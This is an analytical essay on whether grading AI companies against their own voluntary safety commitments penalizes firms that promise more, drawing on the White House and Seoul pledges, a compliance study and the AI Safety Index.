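# Whether scoring AI companies on their conduct penalizes those that make more safety commitments

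## What is scored, and the argument that scoring punishes promises

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many public promises about safety, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish what they find, guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, stop building a model that they cannot make safe. Most of these promises are voluntary, though the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of the practices by law.

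Outside groups now publish scorecards that grade AI companies, and some of the grades depend on whether a company did what it said it would do. One worry is that these grades penalize companies for making promises. A rater who compares conduct with promises can only catch companies that promised something, so a company that published nothing can't lose points this way. A company with a long, detailed safety policy gives the rater dozens of sentences to check, and it may well fall short of one of them. If companies notice this, they may decide to promise less, and the scorecard will have reduced commitments without making the industry any safer.

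### What companies have promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). That paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scores all sixteen companies.

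The text is short. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signatories agreed to

- attack their own models in search of weaknesses, which the field calls red-teaming, with outside experts taking part
- work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model
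- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- give priority to research on risks to society
- build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. The companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public model release within scope, including the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial testing. On societal risk, they "commit generally" to such things as advancing privacy and protecting children. For the July signatories, commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company could release a model somewhat behind the frontier without having to publish a report on it. For the September signatories, as Wang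 and colleagues explain, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

In May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, which included most of the large American developers, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy containing further promises about how the company tests for and responds to severe risks from its most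 capable models.

The signatories also agreed on what the frameworks would contain. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's archive copy of the text, companies agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot. They may change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the change and their reasons, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

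Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

### Inside a safety framework

METR breaks the frameworks down into nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of internal or external accountability, and a way of updating the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and only eight set conditions under which they would halt development.

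OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds and commits not to deploy any that reach High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

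The commitment is conditional: if a model has certain capabilities, OpenAI will take certain steps before proceeding. An outsider can check part of this, such as whether OpenAI described its safeguards before it released a model it had classed as High. The word "sufficiently" is harder to check, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The thresholds still matter in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

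### Commitment, breach, revision, silence, ambition

The argument about scoring turns on a handful of words, and it goes wrong quickly if they blur into each other.

A *commitment* is a company's public statement that it will do, or refrain from doing, something an outsider could in principle check. A *breach* is conduct that falls short of a commitment in force at the time. Many breaches may never come to light. A *recorded breach* is one that an outsider has detected and documented. Even a failing grade may not be a recorded breach. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an item whenever they found too little public evidence that it had kept that part of its promise, and they point out that a company might have kept it but published nothing.

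*Silence* means making no commitment on a practice, whether or not the company follows it. A silent company may be behaving very well, but it may also have broken an earlier promise by staying silent. Mistral AI promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025, and in December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed it among six signatories that had not published one. That is one recorded breach, but a rater could not check for breaches of the framework's individual terms because there was no published framework.

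A *revision* is a change to a commitment before it falls due, and a weakening revision lowers what the company promises. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has gone through nine versions since September 2023. Under earlier versions, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It has since moved its most ambitious measures into a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a weakening revision, because Anthropic now promises less on this point than it did. That alone does not make it a breach, since a company that lowers a promise in good time and then meets the lower one has kept its word.

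*Ambition* is how much a set of commitments would require of a company if it kept them. It depends on scope (which models and risks they cover), strictness (how demanding the measures are) and specificity (how exactly the company says what it will do). A framework can do well on scope and badly on specificity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, welcomes the framework's coverage of misaligned models inside the company. But it complains that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

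### Three things a rater can grade

*Policy scoring* grades the text of a company's commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for twelve frameworks. The scores are low. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%, about three times the current median. The paper also finds that many commitments are too vague to tell whether the company kept them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to grade conduct instead of text.

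*Adherence scoring* grades a company's conduct against its own commitments. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each a verbatim excerpt. For each of the sixteen signatories, they looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the company had done what each item describes. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Because all sixteen had signed essentially the same text, their scores are comparable, unlike scores against sixteen separate frameworks. But companies that never signed, such as xAI, get no score rather than a low one.

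*Common-standard scoring* grades every company's conduct against the same list of practices or outcomes, whatever the company has or hasn't promised. Wang and colleagues describe a well-known example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about matters such as their training data, their models' risks and how people use the models.

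Three hypothetical companies each release a model. The first promised to publish a safety report at release but did not. The second made no such promise and published no report. The third also made no promise but published one.

| | Promised, did not publish | Never promised, did not publish | Never promised, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy scoring | Gains credit for the promise | No credit | No credit |
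| Adherence scoring | Loses credit for the breach | Nothing to grade | Nothing to grade |
| Common-standard scoring | No credit | No credit | Gains credit |

Under policy scoring, the company that broke its promise ranks first, and the only company that published a report gets no credit for it. Common-standard scoring reverses that result. Adherence scoring penalizes only the company that broke its promise and gives the other two the same score, although one published a report and the other did not.

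The effect also depends on how the rater handles "nothing to grade". If the rater leaves the item out of the average, companies that made no promise keep whatever score they earned elsewhere. If the rater enters a zero, making no promise lowers the score as much as breaking one. A single scorecard can mix all three kinds of scoring, so the same promise may raise a company's score in one row and lower it in another.

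### The argument in four premises

The claim that scoring punishes promises needs four things to be true.

1. The more commitments a company makes, and the more specific they are, the more chances it creates for a recorded breach.
2. Ratings mark a company down more for a breach than for silence.
3. Companies respond by promising less, or by promising more vaguely.
4. The promises that disappear would have improved safety, or would have told outsiders something they could not otherwise know.

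Premise 1 is about how exposed a company is to recorded failures. If a company promises a safety report with every major release, anyone can check online whether a release came without one, but it is hard to identify a date on which a company failed to advance privacy. When Wang and colleagues tried to score the vaguer White House commitments, they had to ask what would count as satisfactory progress on privacy. The premise leaves open whether a company that promises more behaves worse, since it may behave much better and still give the rater more failures to record.

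Premise 2 is that when two companies behave the same way, and only one had promised to do better, that company gets the lower grade. For example, both might release a model without a safety report after only one had promised a report. The premise requires raters to dislike the broken promise more than the same omission by a company that made no promise, not just to dislike broken promises in general.

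Premise 3 is a causal claim about companies rather than raters. A company may cut a promise because the science has changed, a competitor is catching up, or its lawyers are nervous, but the argument works only if the prospect of a bad score is one of the reasons. A company could also weaken a promise in ways that are hard to see from outside, such as changing "will" to "aims to" or removing the number from a threshold. A related response in corporate climate reporting is called greenhushing, where a company deliberately says little about its existing environmental targets or practices.

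Premise 4 is needed because a promise can be worthless. Wang and colleagues warn that signing up to voluntary measures can create the illusion of significant action at a company that changes nothing. Little is lost if companies drop promises like that, but losing commitments that change what a company does would be a real loss. Anthropic, for example, counts it as a past success of its policy that ambitious public goals worked as a "forcing function", pushing the company to do safety work it might otherwise have put off.

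The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. For example, if raters punish breaches harshly but companies ignore the raters, scoring won't reduce the number of promises. Even if all four premises are true, the argument shows only that scoring has a drawback. A company with a bad score might also respond by keeping its promise next time, and that benefit would have to be weighed against the drawback.

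The argument applies directly only to adherence scoring. People often call its target "conduct-based scoring", but that phrase also covers common-standard scoring, since both grade what a company did. Under a common standard, a company that neither promised nor published a safety report loses as many marks as one that promised a report and failed to publish it, so it gains nothing by not promising. A promise could still affect a common-standard score indirectly, for instance if a detailed framework shows the rater where to look for problems.

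## How a company that promises more can show more breaches

Premise 1, that more promises and more specific promises create more chances for a recorded breach, is mostly arithmetic. If a company makes N commitments, breaks each with probability q, and an outsider detects and documents each breach with probability r, the expected number of recorded breaches is N × q × r.

Only q measures how well the company keeps its promises. N measures how much it has promised, and r depends on how clearly it wrote those promises, how much it publishes about its conduct, and how hard anyone looks for breaches.

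Take two invented companies. Company A has made 40 specific commitments and company B has made five vague ones.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments (N) | 40 | 5 |
| Chance of breaking each one (q) | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that outsiders detect a breach (r) | 80% | 20% |
| Expected breaches | 4 | 2 |
| Expected recorded breaches | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one recorded breach | 96% | 34% |
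| Expected recorded breaches per commitment | 8% | 8% |

Each commitment at either company has an 8% chance of becoming a recorded breach (0.1 × 0.8 for A, 0.4 × 0.2 for B). If breaches are independent, A has about a 4% chance of a clean record across its 40 commitments (0.92^40), while B has about a 66% chance across its five (0.92^5).

Suppose company A makes 40 safety promises and breaks four, while company B makes five and breaks two. B breaks its promises at four times A's rate. But a rater who counts breaches will probably find about three at A and none at B, and a journalist who needs only one breach for a story will almost certainly find it at A. The count has some meaning, since A does commit more breaches, but it leaves out the 36 promises A keeps and the three B keeps.

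The 96% chance of at least one breach depends on the assumption that breaches are independent, but the expected count of 3.2 does not. If A's breaches tended to happen together, for example because one rushed product launch led it to break many promises at once, its expected count would stay the same but it would have a better chance of a clean record.

### Counts and rates

A's expected count of detected breaches is eight times B's. A made eight times as many promises and broke them a quarter as often, but outsiders were four times as likely to catch each breach. If a rater divides by the number of commitments, the two companies get the same score, because A's better conduct and greater visibility cancel exactly in this example. The rater no longer penalizes A for promising more, but still can't tell that A is much more reliable.

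A company controls two things that affect how visible its breaches are. One is specificity, which is whether an outsider with the evidence could tell if the company broke its promise. The other is disclosure, which is whether the outsider can get the evidence at all. Suppose A's promises are always specific enough to judge, and outsiders can find the evidence 80% of the time. B's promises are specific enough 40% of the time, and outsiders can find the evidence half the time. Outsiders would then see 80% of A's breaches and 20% of B's.

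If B rewrote its five promises to be as clear as A's and changed nothing else, its recorded breach rate would rise from 8% to 20%. If it also published as much about its conduct as A does, the rate would reach 32%, four times the original, even though B had behaved the same and only become easier to check. A could likewise cut its recorded rate from 8% to 3.2% by making its promises as vague as B's original wording.

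So a rate corrects for the number of promises, but not for how specific they are or how much the company discloses. Dividing by only the commitments the rater could check would recover the true rates of 10% and 40%, provided those commitments are typical of the rest, but B would have only one checked commitment on average.

These effects are less clear in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. Two people independently scored each of 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and ambiguous wording was a core reason for the disagreements. On the vaguest items, the team gave credit for constructive steps even when the company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection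 of child sexual exploitation. It would have been easier to fail Meta on a more specific promise. But vague wording didn't always help. Only two of the sixteen companies got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, because the scorers wrote their own criteria for what that would involve.

Disclosure is a risk for a company when the rater has to prove that it broke a promise, but it can help when the company has to prove that it kept the promise. Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence as zero, so publishing more could easily raise a company's score and would rarely lower it.

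### Easy promises

Another problem with breach rates is that they depend on how hard the promises are to keep. A company can achieve a very low rate by promising only what it was going to do anyway.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties. They were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties even though enforcement plays little part. The managerial school blamed most lapses on ambiguous wording, limited capacity, or social and economic change, and thought punishment was usually a mistake.

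Downs and colleagues accept the finding about compliance but reject the lesson drawn from it. They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same low number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't learn much from counting mistakes unless she knows how hard the pieces were.

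States can choose treaties they expect to be able to keep, so Downs and colleagues want to control for a treaty's *depth*, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is close to ambition, but a promise that looks strict on paper can still be shallow if everyone who signs it already meets it.

In a model that connects a treaty's depth to compliance, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs if they had no treaty. Under a treaty, each country does best in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The threat of retaliation, in which the other country raises its own tariffs for a while, keeps each country from cheating. With the model's numbers, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation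 can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If countries are unwilling to punish each other, they can sustain only shallow treaties, and they will comply with those very well.

Their historical cases fit this pattern. They call the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most compliance problems. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two American conversions were closer to 36,000. They put the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals at the other end, where most of the cuts in emissions came before states had ratified it. A rater who ranked treaties by compliance alone would favour the Montreal Protocol, partly because it required less.

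The paper shows that you can't tell from a compliance rate whether a treaty's promises are deep or shallow. It doesn't show that high compliance usually means shallow promises, because it presents its cases as counterexamples to a general claim rather than as typical treaties. It also acknowledges that its measure of depth is crude, since it requires a guess about what states would have done without the treaty.

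Companies scored best on the White House commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but Wang and colleagues point out that many earned the points automatically because they make no audio or image models. All sixteen companies got credit for reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, which costs money and wins few customers. Some of those eleven may be protecting their weights but keeping the details secret, which a company can have good reasons to do.

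Companies that promise only what they can deliver have a decent defense. Promises are useful because people can rely on them, so a company that works out what it can do before promising it is behaving well. Downs and colleagues themselves say that there is nothing wrong with modest treaties as such, and that states will rarely put great effort into negotiating agreements they will continually violate. Even a shallow promise can do some good. If a company already publishes safety reports, promising to continue makes it more awkward to stop when a launch is running late.

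A company can also have good reason to be careful about what it counts as a promise. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the conduct of AI developers, advises companies to explain their plans for various situations but to keep those plans distinct from binding commitments. A company that took this advice would have fewer commitments and a better compliance rate without hiding anything.

A company with a 95% compliance rate may be disciplined, or it may have made promises that are easy to keep. One with a 70% rate may be careless, or it may have made ambitious promises. The rater has to look at the promises to tell which.

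### The charge against Google

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. It labelled the release "experimental" and opened it to all free users within days. According to TIME, a senior Google product director said on April 3 that the company would publish a card at the production launch and had already run safety tests. Google published the first card 22 days after release, with a brief section on safety. On April 28 it added details of specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

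By then the press had already made the accusation. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compared the missing model card with three pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Google had made similar promises three times, so one missing document could count as three breaches. This shows the effect of N in practice and why breaches often aren't independent.

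The most formal charge came on August 29, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the activist group PauseAI UK. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust". An accompanying document, PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful. It claims that Google violated only the spirit of its commitment to assess risks before deployment. But it claims that Google explicitly violated its commitment to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess a model's risks, because Google wouldn't say whether governments had tested the model even when reporters asked.

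In April, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It also finally answered the question about governments, saying it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, but only after the public release.

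The charge that Google reported late is weaker than the charge that it stayed silent about government testing. Companies promised at Seoul to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations, and at the White House to "publish reports" on significant new releases, but neither promise set a deadline. Google had also promised an explanation of government testing and for months gave none. That promise had no deadline either, so careful raters could disagree about whether Google broke it or honoured it late.

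Some possible breaches are also much easier to spot than others. The missing model card was obvious on the first day, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had skipped any tests. In a post on X reported by Kahn and Nolan, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might have finished it and withheld the results. Only the first possibility would suggest that Google had released the model before it knew the risks.

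PauseAI UK ends the letter by demanding that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and say for each release who tested the model and when. These demands seem reasonable, and each would make Google's next lapse easier to prove. If Google had promised a report on the day of public release, nobody would have needed to argue about whether an "experimental" release counted as deployment.

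DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an improved version of its V3 model in the same week. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, led with the charge that Google had broken its promises to governments, and later gave DeepSeek's release one line. DeepSeek had not signed the White House commitments or those made at the Seoul summit, where Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Whatever DeepSeek published about safety, a critic couldn't accuse it of breaking those promises. It had joined a similar set of Chinese industry commitments around the end of 2024, but the newsletter didn't mention them.

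This contrast is only suggestive. The newsletter doesn't describe DeepSeek's safety documentation, so it shows what each company could be accused of, but not that the two behaved alike. Google was also claiming to have the best model in the world, which invites more scrutiny. And Transformer treated the broken promise as a smaller problem than the fact that nobody outside Google could tell whether the model was safe. A critic could make that second complaint about any developer that releases a powerful model without a safety report.

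The number of promises also doesn't explain why Google got a letter and other signatories didn't. According to TIME, xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had come 22 days late. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". PauseAI UK's director told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so r depends partly on where a company has its offices.

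### Do companies that promise more break fewer promises?

N, q and r are probably related, although the arithmetic so far treats them as independent. Careful companies may make more promises and also keep more of them. Announcing a good action may also make a lab more likely to carry it out, as AI Lab Watch argues. A company that expects outsiders to catch a breach has more reason to avoid one, so a higher r could lower q.

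Downs and colleagues describe a case in which a more specific and checkable promise produced far fewer breaches. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, but an inspector could check whether a ship had them, and compliance became almost perfect. However, ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues think this penalty was crucial, and voluntary AI commitments have no comparable one.

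There is limited evidence from AI companies. Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed sooner did more of what they had committed to, or at least published more evidence of it.

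But all sixteen had signed nearly the same text, so these figures don't compare companies that made many promises with companies that made few. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies may have signed early because the commitments were easy for them to keep.

Even if the objection is right that companies that promise more are more reliable, better conduct probably won't protect a company with many clear promises from a rater who simply counts breaches. For company A's expected count to fall to B's 0.4, A would have to break one promise in 80 instead of one in ten. B breaks two in five, so A would have to break its promises 32 times less often than B. If the rater uses rates, four times less often is enough, and A already achieves that. A difference of four times between a careful company and a careless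 one is easy to believe, but a difference of 32 times is much harder to believe.

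## How published AI scorecards treat broken promises and silence

Premise 2 is that raters mark companies down more harshly for a recorded breach than for silence. A proper test would compare two companies that behaved identically after only one of them had promised to do better. No published scorecard includes an exact pair like this, but a few include near matches.

### How the AI Safety Index works

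One of the broadest scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered.

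Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they knew well. The institute converts the grades to numbers on the American scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain score, then averages the six domain scores for the overall score.

The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer can treat a broken promise as the most important factor in the domain, as barely relevant, or as anything in between. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how each reviewer treated broken promises.

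Reviewers get a written scale for each domain. For safety frameworks, an F means "no credible framework", a D a weak and vague one, and a B a robust one with minor gaps. On this scale, a company that publishes nothing should get an F even if it behaves well. The scale doesn't include whether a company follows its framework.

Two other domains are about conduct. Risk assessment covers the tests a company has carried out, and current harms covers outcomes, such as its models' results on safety benchmarks and the serious incidents they have been involved in. Information sharing mostly covers disclosure, but it also gives some credit for participation, such as signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

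The Index mostly combines policy scoring with common-standard scoring, and neither gives a company much reason to avoid making promises. Any penalty for breaking a promise would be at the reviewers' discretion.

### What a framework is worth

| Company | Published a framework? | Safety frameworks grade | Overall score | Overall grade | Overall grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
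| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | No | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The four companies with the highest framework grades also have the four highest overall scores. Some overlap is expected because the framework grade makes up a sixth of the overall score, but the top four would stay in the same order if the institute left that grade out.

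You can roughly estimate how much a framework raises a company's score. The institute appears to round down when it turns scores into letters, since Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ and a B- starts at 2.7. If it does the same within domains, a company that went from an F to a B- for its framework would gain two to three points in that domain, or a third to half a point overall. That would raise Mistral from 0.33 to between 0.66 and 0.83, and from last place to seventh. So silence lowers a company's score on this scorecard, though not by a huge amount.

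This doesn't refute premise 2. Anthropic might score well because it is careful, and might have scored better if it had promised less. Testing the premise requires comparing companies that did the same thing after promising different things.

The four companies without frameworks allow a rough test of whether reviewers penalize a broken promise on top of a missing framework. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI) promised at Seoul to publish a framework and haven't. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, and they haven't published a framework either. If reviewers do penalize the broken promise, Mistral and Z.ai should have scored lower than Alibaba and DeepSeek.

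The two companies that broke the promise got the same grades for safety frameworks as the two that never made it, with one F and one D- in each pair. Each pair also got one D and one D- for information sharing, the domain in which the institute tracks the Seoul commitments.

This evidence is limited. It covers only four companies, and letter grades can hide differences of a few tenths of a point. The evidence sheet for safety frameworks listed the Seoul commitments beside Mistral but not beside Z.ai, so a reviewer could easily have missed that Z.ai had broken the same promise. Reviewers also scored Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher for having dedicated safety teams.

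Still, the reviewers' comments are consistent with the grades. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies with no framework got some credit for signing joint safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". If anything, signing helped Mistral slightly, even though it hadn't done what it promised.

### Why xAI scored below two companies with no framework

xAI looks like a good example for anyone who thinks that promising is a mistake. It has published a framework and Z.ai and Alibaba haven't, yet it scored 0.65 to their 0.88 and 0.87. The domain grades suggest a different explanation.

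| Domain | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | F | C- | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- |
| Information sharing | D | D | D |

xAI matches or beats Z.ai in every domain except current harms. The difference between an F and a C- in that one domain is worth between 0.17 and 0.33 points overall, and the actual gap between the two companies is 0.23. Without current harms, they would be about level. Alibaba also did better than xAI on governance, but current harms accounts for most of that gap too.

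xAI failed current harms because of what its product did. Reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce child sexual abuse material on a large scale and to make nude images of real people, including minors. A company that had never promised anything would presumably have received the same grade for this.

xAI's framework seems to have helped it a little. Its D for safety frameworks is one step above the D- that Z.ai and Alibaba got without publishing one. That is a small reward, and the reviewers explained why: xAI's framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions, and it has no procedure that connects its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. A company with a thin framework gets little credit for it, but that is different from losing marks for having one.

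xAI's fall since the previous edition doesn't look like a penalty for promising either. In December 2025 it ranked fourth, ahead of both Z.ai and Alibaba, as Fortune (2025) reported. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI and Meta with "meaningful steps" towards publishing structured frameworks, though it called them limited. xAI's framework dates from August 2025 and didn't change between the two editions.

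The institute also added two indicators to current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use. For the first time since the Index began, xAI didn't return the survey. That may have lowered its score here, since the survey lets companies describe practices they haven't published.

### Companies that weakened their pledges

The reviewers were scathing about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for backing away from promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of the institute's main recommendations is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse the change.

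This anger is much harder to find in the grades. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same. The grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai also fell, although the reviewers didn't accuse any of these three of weakening a pledge to pause.

The comparison covers fewer companies than it seems to, because some of the changes came before the first of the two editions. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind had already removed its pause commitment in the version it published that September. Only Anthropic and Meta weakened their commitments between the two editions, and neither got a lower overall grade afterwards.

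OpenAI's drop from C+ to C is also less meaningful than it sounds. Its score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, and one sentence in the institute's report gives it a C+. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, its overall score would rise by one forty-second of a point, or about 0.024, which is enough for a C+.

Anthropic's overall score was 2.64 in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later. Over the same year, its grade for safety frameworks rose from the C range to a B-, the best of any company, even though Anthropic had dropped the commitment that reviewers most wanted it to keep. The reviewers praised the rest of the framework, especially its detail on thresholds and threat models and its provisions for outside review.

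The published grades don't show how much reviewers care about weakened promises. Reviewers may give them little weight when grading, or Anthropic might have received a B+ if it had kept the old commitment.

Weakening a promise is also different from breaking it, so even a clear penalty here would be only indirect evidence for premise 2. It would show that reviewers compare companies with their own past promises, and a company that made none can't lose points that way.

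The press coverage had a different emphasis from the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) opened with the weakened commitments and mentioned the failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral further down. The headline was about the top-scoring companies because they had pledges to retreat from. A company that worries about its reputation may care more about that headline than about a tenth of a point on its score.

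### Whistleblowers and the military

The governance domain includes something close to adherence scoring. Reviewers compared companies' policies on protecting employees who report safety concerns with how the companies had treated such employees, and found mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. They most sharply criticized Meta, which had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing the company.

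Companies with no whistleblowing policy got lower grades than companies criticized for not living up to theirs. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no policy and no reported cases of retaliation, and all three got an F. The reviewers criticized Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for not living up to their policies, but these companies got a D+, a C and a C-, respectively.

This is fairly good evidence against premise 2, because the reviewers noted the gap between promise and conduct and still graded these companies above the silent ones. It isn't conclusive, because the domain also covers how a company is set up and whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, which could have raised Meta's grade. The reviewers also disagreed about what a lack of evidence meant. Some found "not much to evaluate" at the silent companies, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation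 there.

Military use better supports the view that scorecards penalize companies that make more commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and have since reversed those policies. xAI and Mistral are also seeking defense work, and xAI has said it will deploy its systems "without ideological constraints". Anthropic still refuses to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed only Anthropic's military work, criticizing its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school.

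That looks a lot like a company with limits getting more scrutiny than a company with none, but Anthropic's promises may have had nothing to do with it. The reviewers were responding to a reported event with many deaths, and Anthropic had been early to work with the military. Despite the criticism, Anthropic got a B- for current harms, the highest grade in that domain, while xAI and Mistral failed it.

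### Giving every company the same promises

Every company in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments made the same number of promises, which removes one of the biggest complications. The gap between OpenAI's score of 83.3% and Apple's 13% must come from what the companies did and how much they published about it, not from Apple having promised more.

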